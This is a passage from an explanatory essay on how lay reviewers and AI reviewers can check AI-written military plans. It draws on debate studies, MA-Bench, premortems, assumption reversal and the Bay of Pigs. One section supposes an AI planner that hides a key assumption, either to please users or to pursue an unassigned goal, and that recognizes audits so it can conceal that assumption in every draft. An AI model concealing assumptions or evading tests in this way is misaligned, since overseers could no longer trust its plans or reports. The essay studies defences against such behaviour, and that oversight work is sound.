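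Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted independent votes after a debate and gave confident people more weight, groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Unlike in Epstein's AI panel, confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy. People who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone. Three lay reviewers should therefore probably write down their verdicts and confidence before they discuss them.

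A debate needs a question with two sides, but the most serious fault in a plan may be one nobody has thought to ask about. For example, two AI systems can debate whether five helicopters can move 1,200 people in 20 hours. If neither mentions the heat, the judge will choose between two arguments that leave it out.

Debate may also help less as planning systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, one of them a wargame. Debate did best when the games were compared at the same gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but every method failed more often as the system under review grew stronger.

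### Do the planner and the reviewer miss the same things?

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may share the planner's blind spots. Suppose a plan should cover 100 points and omits 40. A reviewer who misses 40 percent of points at random would overlook 16 of those omissions. But a reviewer who tends to miss the same kinds of points as the planner might overlook 80 percent of the omissions, leaving 32 gaps in the reviewed plan.

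Several results suggest that AI systems from different companies are more alike than human experts are. Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0 percent of their criticisms, and pairs of human reviewers in 3.1 percent. In MA-Bench, graders from three companies agreed with one another more closely (kappas of 0.61 to 0.70) than any of them agreed with the planners (0.34 to 0.54), though the two comparisons used different sets of items. In the wargame experiment, replacing one company's umpire with another's changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same umpire did.

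This evidence is indirect. Two reviewers may raise the same criticism because it is correct, and graders who agree may both be right. To measure shared blind spots, researchers would have to plant faults in plans, take the ones the planning system missed, and count how many the reviewing system missed too. However, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), on a trial at the AI conference AAAI, supports the concern. Human reviewers there reported that the AI reviews raised points a person would struggle to find but overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

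Defenders of AI review can reply that a reviewer from another company, with different information and a checklist written by people, should share fewer of the planner's blind spots. The evidence for using different companies is mixed. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of seven AI judges. After discussion, the accuracy of panels that mixed models from three companies rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of single-model panels fell slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. But the members of the mixed panels had also been given different personas, so the companies may not explain the whole difference. Using three companies also did not prevent the overlap among the scientific reviewers.

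Giving the reviewing system different information may help more. If the packet omits how heat affects helicopters, two AI systems that work only from the packet may both accept 24 passengers. A reviewing system that also has the aircraft's performance tables and the weather forecast can check that number against them. The lay reviewer doesn't have to understand the tables, but needs to know that they exist and obtain them. Before it reads the plan, a reviewing system can also list what the plan should contain, so that the planner's choices do not influence the list.

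Human-written checklists have the best support because MA-Bench directly tested an AI system's use of them. They may also reduce favouritism. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked whether graders gave higher marks to models from their own company and found a difference of at most 0.03 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. But the experts wrote a new checklist for each crisis, and few staffs could do that for every plan. A pilot could instead write ten questions about helicopter lifts that lay reviewers could reuse. The list would still miss whatever was unusual about one operation, such as a ship with room to land only two of the five helicopters at a time.

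## A worked review of an AI-written plan

The techniques in RAND's research and the red teaming handbooks were designed for plans written by people. Some act on the reviewer's own thinking or on the document, so they should work no matter who wrote the plan. Others act on the planners, and are much less useful when the planner is a machine.

### What carries over to a machine author

In a premortem, reviewers treat a plan's failure as certain, which they can do just as well if a language model wrote the plan. A similar exercise may also help the model itself. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of failures in AI-written plans, compares two ways for models to improve their own drafts. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 simulated a plan's consequences beforehand, they had 73 to 80 percent fewer immediate failures and 69 to 72 percent fewer latent ones, which stay hidden at first. Self-criticism cut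 their total failures by just over 40 percent. These results only indirectly support giving AI planners a premortem, because the models simulated whether a plan would fail instead of assuming that it had.

A premortem loses most of its social benefit when an AI system writes the plan, because the system has no junior member who noticed a problem and kept quiet. However, the officers who assembled the planning packet may have kept quiet about problems they noticed.

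Interviews with the authors, which RAND's researchers relied on to confirm implicit assumptions, are also less useful. An AI system will answer the same questions, but researchers disagree about how much its answers reveal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models may give coherent but misleading reasons, and that these reasons can change even when the input is the same. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

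An explanation can therefore be a useful clue, but it still needs checking. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest change to a text that would reverse their own answer, then tested whether the answer reversed. Larger models succeeded much more often, but the researchers still advise testing such explanations. A reviewer can do the same by asking the system which fact would most change its plan, changing that fact, and having the system write the plan again.

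Models seem to be poor at predicting which questions their conclusions will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times from the same scouting reports. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the "cruxes", factual questions that the forecasts disagreed on and that could have changed the result. They also asked the model to predict the cruxes from the reports. After they grouped similar cruxes, only 13.4 percent of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Random labelling would have produced 39.2 percent, so the model mostly named the wrong questions.

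A single finished forecast yielded only 28.6 percent of the cruxes found across all nine. Five forecasts yielded 61 percent, and seven yielded 83 percent. These forecasts had two possible outcomes, and Reber and colleagues leave open how to find the cruxes of a plan. Still, a reviewer would be wise to ask for several drafts from the same packet and note where they differ before asking the system to explain any of them.

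### Reversing an assumption

Comparing drafts does not reveal an assumption that all of them share. To find out how much depends on such an assumption, the reviewer can have the plan rewritten as if the assumption were false. RAND's fifth step already includes this kind of replanning, which Dewar and colleagues call the most labour-intensive part of their method. They worked through four failed assumptions in a three-day workshop, whereas an AI system can write a new draft in minutes.

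A fair test needs some preparation:

1. Choose one assumption and decide which parts of the plan ought to change if it is false.
2. Make a copy of the packet in which it is false, and correct every document that mentions it. If no document does, add a sentence stating the opposite.
3. Make another copy with an irrelevant change of about the same length in the same place.
4. Have the system write several plans from the original packet and from each copy, and count how many contain the parts chosen in step 1.

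The drafts from the original packet show how much plans vary when nothing has changed, and the variation can be large. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which models made different decisions in a simulated crisis when researchers reworded the prompt or ran the same prompt again.

The irrelevant change is a precaution suggested by Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Small open models chose between candidates and explained why they had rejected one, for example because its profile did not mention a director's death. Rastogi added the missing information and asked again. In a test of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not hold for three other models. In another test, the same irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the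 model had criticized than in one it had not mentioned. An edit in a sensitive part of a plan may therefore change the plan, whatever the edit's content.

About 32 percent of the models' specific complaints were also wrong, because the profile contained the fact flagged as missing. If a planning system reports that the packet does not cover something, the reviewer should check the packet.

Three drafts from each packet are too few to show that the change to the packet affected the plan. Suppose all three drafts from the original packet send people to a certain port and none of the three from the changed packet does. If the change had no effect, the three port drafts would still all come from the same packet 10 percent of the time (2 of the 20 possible arrangements). With five drafts from each packet and the same complete split, the figure falls below 1 percent (2 of 252).

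The reviewer's reading time soon becomes the limit. Reversing six assumptions singly and in pairs gives 21 versions of the packet, and five 3,000-word drafts of each come to 315,000 words. RAND's advice to take one assumption at a time is still sensible, even though planning now takes little effort.

### A planner that conceals an assumption

The techniques were designed for planners who overlook an assumption by mistake and are willing to correct the plan when someone points it out. A planner that deliberately hides an assumption may also give misleading answers about it.

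The Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961 is a well-documented human example. The CIA trained and directed a brigade of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it within days. Vandenbroucke (1984), in *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles*, studied the private notes of the CIA's director at the time. President John F. Kennedy wanted a quiet landing that the United States could disown, without American forces fighting, but he also expected it to set off a revolt. Dulles wrote that the planners never objected, although a quiet landing made a revolt impossible. They feared that arguing might turn Kennedy against the action they needed. They also expected that in a crisis he would authorize whatever was required "rather than permit the enterprise to fail".

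That was a load-bearing assumption, but the plan Kennedy approved did not state it. It proved false, because he did not authorize enough help to save the landing. *Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses, 1995) places more emphasis on misunderstanding between the CIA and the White House. On either account, Kennedy had not learned from talking to the planners what they were relying on.

Some checks don't depend on the planner's honesty. Kennedy believed that if the landing went badly, the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains and fight as guerrillas. This had been realistic at the original landing site, but about eighty miles of often impassable swamp lay between the Bay of Pigs and the mountains. As Vandenbroucke points out, a glance at a map would have shown the problem, and reading a map that way takes no military training. A reviewer could also have asked for a version of the plan in which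 the president refuses any further help, which would have forced the planners to describe a way out or admit that they had none.

An AI system might leave out an assumption because it has learned to please its users, or because it is pursuing a goal they did not give it. The reviewer usually cannot tell which, but can compare the plan with a map or the packet either way. Reversing an assumption is a weaker check, since a system that recognizes the test could hide the assumption in every draft. The reviewer should make the changed packet look ordinary, avoid announcing an audit, and have a system from another developer write a plan from the same documents. The premortem trials did not test how well the technique works when the planner is deceptive.

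### The Gulf Guardian brief

Gulf Guardian, one of the ten fictional crises in MA-Bench, is also set in Cuba. Its packet has twelve documents totaling about 80,000 characters, and experts wrote 165 requirements for it. In the scenario, the Cuban government is accused of atrocities against civilians. Russia and China have vetoed a United Nations resolution that would have authorized a force to protect the civilians. The American president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast without UN approval and threatened a forceful response to further killings.

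The staff must also plan for operations ashore and for regime change, but these operations are for planning only unless the national leadership decides otherwise. Under the packet, the staff must keep these plans separate from the protective operation "in fact and in perception", so that Havana, Moscow and Beijing cannot present that operation as an invasion.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues print parts of a mission analysis brief that Claude Opus 5 wrote from this packet, and the quotations below come from their paper. The review is an illustration based only on those passages, and nobody has run it on the full brief. A mission analysis also contains no chosen course of action, so it offers less to examine with RAND's method than a finished plan would.

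A reviewer might begin with five assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Willing regional partners and the UN" will take in Cubans "once terms are agreed" | The brief's list of assumptions |
| The partners will agree terms before American ships need somewhere to land people | Illustration, inferred from the assumption above |
| Protecting civilians will weaken the regime | The commander's approach, which the brief does not explain |
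| Other governments will see the protective operation as separate from regime change | Illustration, inferred from the packet |
| A no-fly zone and a warning will stop the killings | Illustration, inferred from the president's declaration |

A civilian can question the last assumption by asking whether the killers use aircraft. If they are police with rifles, closing the airspace may not stop them.

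The first assumption is logically faulty because almost nothing could prove it wrong. If a government refuses to take anyone in, it was not a "willing" partner, and if talks drag on for months, the terms have not been agreed. Yet the researchers told the model to state each assumption so that someone could later confirm or deny it. A testable version might be that Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas will agree by day 10 to take 5,000 people between them. The date and number are invented, and the staff would have to supply real ones.

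The coalition document cited in the brief describes only those two countries as willing to receive Cubans, and only until conditions on the island change. It lists Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Mexico for patrols and coordination, but they are wary of onward migration. The United Kingdom has a patrol presence in the Caribbean. The UN refugee agency would only supervise reception. All the terms still have to be arranged, so the assumption is more vulnerable than the word "willing" suggests.

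### Two assumptions through the five steps

The next table takes two of the assumptions through RAND's five steps. Everything in it is illustrative.

| Step | Partners will take in Cubans who leave | Other governments will see protection as separate from regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Is it load-bearing? | Yes. Without them, people stay on American ships or go to the United States, and the force needs more ships, food and doctors. | Yes. The operation has no UN mandate, so it depends on others accepting its stated purpose. |
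| How could it fail? | A government changes its mind, or its reception sites fill up. | Someone leaks the regime-change plan, or an American official talks about removing the government. |
| Signposts | No signed terms by day 10, or sites more than 80 percent full | A partner asks publicly whether an invasion is coming, or withdraws its patrols |
| What shaping must achieve | Give both governments a reason to sign early and keep their agreement | Keep the staffs, documents and public statements for the two tasks separate |
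| What hedging must achieve | Somewhere safe to put people if both governments refuse | A protective operation that can continue if partners leave |

The last two rows say what a remedy has to achieve and leave the method to the staff.

How urgent a hedge is depends on timing. If a government can withdraw its consent overnight and a new reception site takes three weeks to build, the staff has to choose a site, and perhaps start work, before the signpost appears, while the partners are still willing.

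The separation assumption calls mainly for political judgement. One of the experts' requirements for Gulf Guardian is that a brief recognize the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change that nobody has approved. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give this as an example of a requirement but do not report whether this brief met it. A diplomat could judge at least as well as a naval officer how the Cuban government would view a joint headquarters for both tasks.

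Another requirement is to explain how protecting civilians will weaken the Cuban "center of gravity", the main source of the regime's strength. These two requirements are in tension, because the more clearly a staff explains how protection weakens the government, the more useful the document becomes to anyone who wants to call the operation regime change in disguise. The staff might resolve this by describing the aim as reducing the government's ability to kill civilians rather than its ability to govern. Someone with political experience should check that wording, because the document might leak.

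### A short premortem and one reversal

For an illustrative premortem, the reviewer assumes that the operation has failed and writes down two ways it happened.

In one, 4,000 Cubans are aboard American ships with nowhere to land. The Bahamas suspended its offer after a local protest, and Trinidad and Tobago had agreed to take only 600 people. The staff learned this late because it was still negotiating when the patrols began. The brief lists negotiating the partners' "terms, consent, and capacity" as a task, but without a deadline. The reviewer asks that the brief include a deadline and specify what happens if the staff misses it.

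In the other scenario, the no-fly zone has held for six months and the Cuban government is stronger than before. It has blamed the deaths on the Americans, most Cubans have never seen the evidence of the killings, and soldiers still obey orders. The reviewer goes back to the brief to see how protecting civilians was supposed to prevent this. One section lists the regime's weak points and another calls for the release of evidence, but nothing connects them.

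The reviewer then reverses the reception assumption by editing a copy of the packet so that Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas decline to receive anyone. A good brief written from this copy should drop the assumption, record the lack of a destination as a risk, and ask for more shipping or another site. Two other results should worry the staff. If most of the new drafts still contain "willing regional partners", the phrase probably came from the model's training on similar documents and not from the packet. If the drafts drop the phrase but ask for the same ships, the assumption was in the original text but had no effect on the analysis.

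### Sorting the flaws

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe in detail three failures in this brief. The table groups these and two more from the illustrative review by what a reviewer needs to find them.

| Flaw | Source | What finding it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation of how protecting civilians would weaken the regime | The paper | The plan alone |
| An assumption that almost nothing could disprove | Illustration | The plan alone |
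| "Willing regional partners" in place of seven named governments | The paper | Comparison with the packet |
| No distinction between two offers of reception and four wary governments | Illustration | Comparison with the packet |
| No request for information on whether forces are ready for operations ashore and regime change | The paper | Mostly operational expertise |

The missing explanation carries the most weight of the three failures in the paper. A lay reviewer can find it by argument mapping, because the brief includes the regime's weak points and the release of evidence but no link between them. The reviewer would need knowledge of Cuba to supply that link.

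The missing names are less serious, because the brief cites the right paragraph and a staff could look them up. The more serious omission is how the governments' offers differed, which affects how many people the operation can move off its ships. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues observe that a reader who only checked the citations would have passed the brief. The reviewer has to read the cited paragraph and check what the summary left out.

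The last failure is harder to see. The brief includes a question about whether the carrier *Nimitz*, its escorts and an amphibious group will be available, but not about whether the forces for operations ashore and regime change would be ready. It also doesn't connect the question to the commander's recommendation to the national leadership. A lay reader of the packet might notice that a major decision is pending and ask what the commander needs to know first. Someone who has planned a landing would know that a ship can be available while its landing force is untrained, short of equipment or loaded in the wrong order, and would ask about each.

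The three failures fall into three different groups, but they don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers chose them as examples. The illustrative review also had an unfair advantage, because the person who wrote its premortem already knew what was missing. A real test would give the packet and brief to reviewers who had not seen the experts' requirements and count what they found.

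### What a lay reviewer should ask to receive

A reviewer who receives only the finished brief has little chance of finding the second group of flaws. At a minimum, the reviewer should ask for:

- **The packet, in the version the system used.** If someone added an intelligence report later, the system could not have taken it into account. MA-Bench records a digital fingerprint of each document for this reason.
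- **A list of documents the system did not see.** The researchers held back orders and other products that a staff would write after a mission analysis, because they would have given away answers. A headquarters might hold back a document because it is secret. Even if the reviewer cannot read it, knowing that it exists helps explain a gap.
- **The instructions given to the system.** These show what it was supposed to produce and whether a word limit may have cut something out.
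- **Every draft, unedited, and a record of later changes by people.** Another of Claude Opus 5's three briefs on Gulf Guardian named all seven governments. A reviewer comparing the two would have seen the omission before opening the packet.
- **A way to have the plan written again from a changed packet.** If the system runs on a secret network, an officer can make the changes and return the drafts.
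- **The name of an officer responsible for the plan, and an hour with a planner from another staff.** The outside planner can look for the third group of flaws.

The reviewer should also ask to see the plan again after the commander chooses a course of action. Until then, the staff has not had to decide how many ships to send or where to land people, so it may not yet have made assumptions about those choices.
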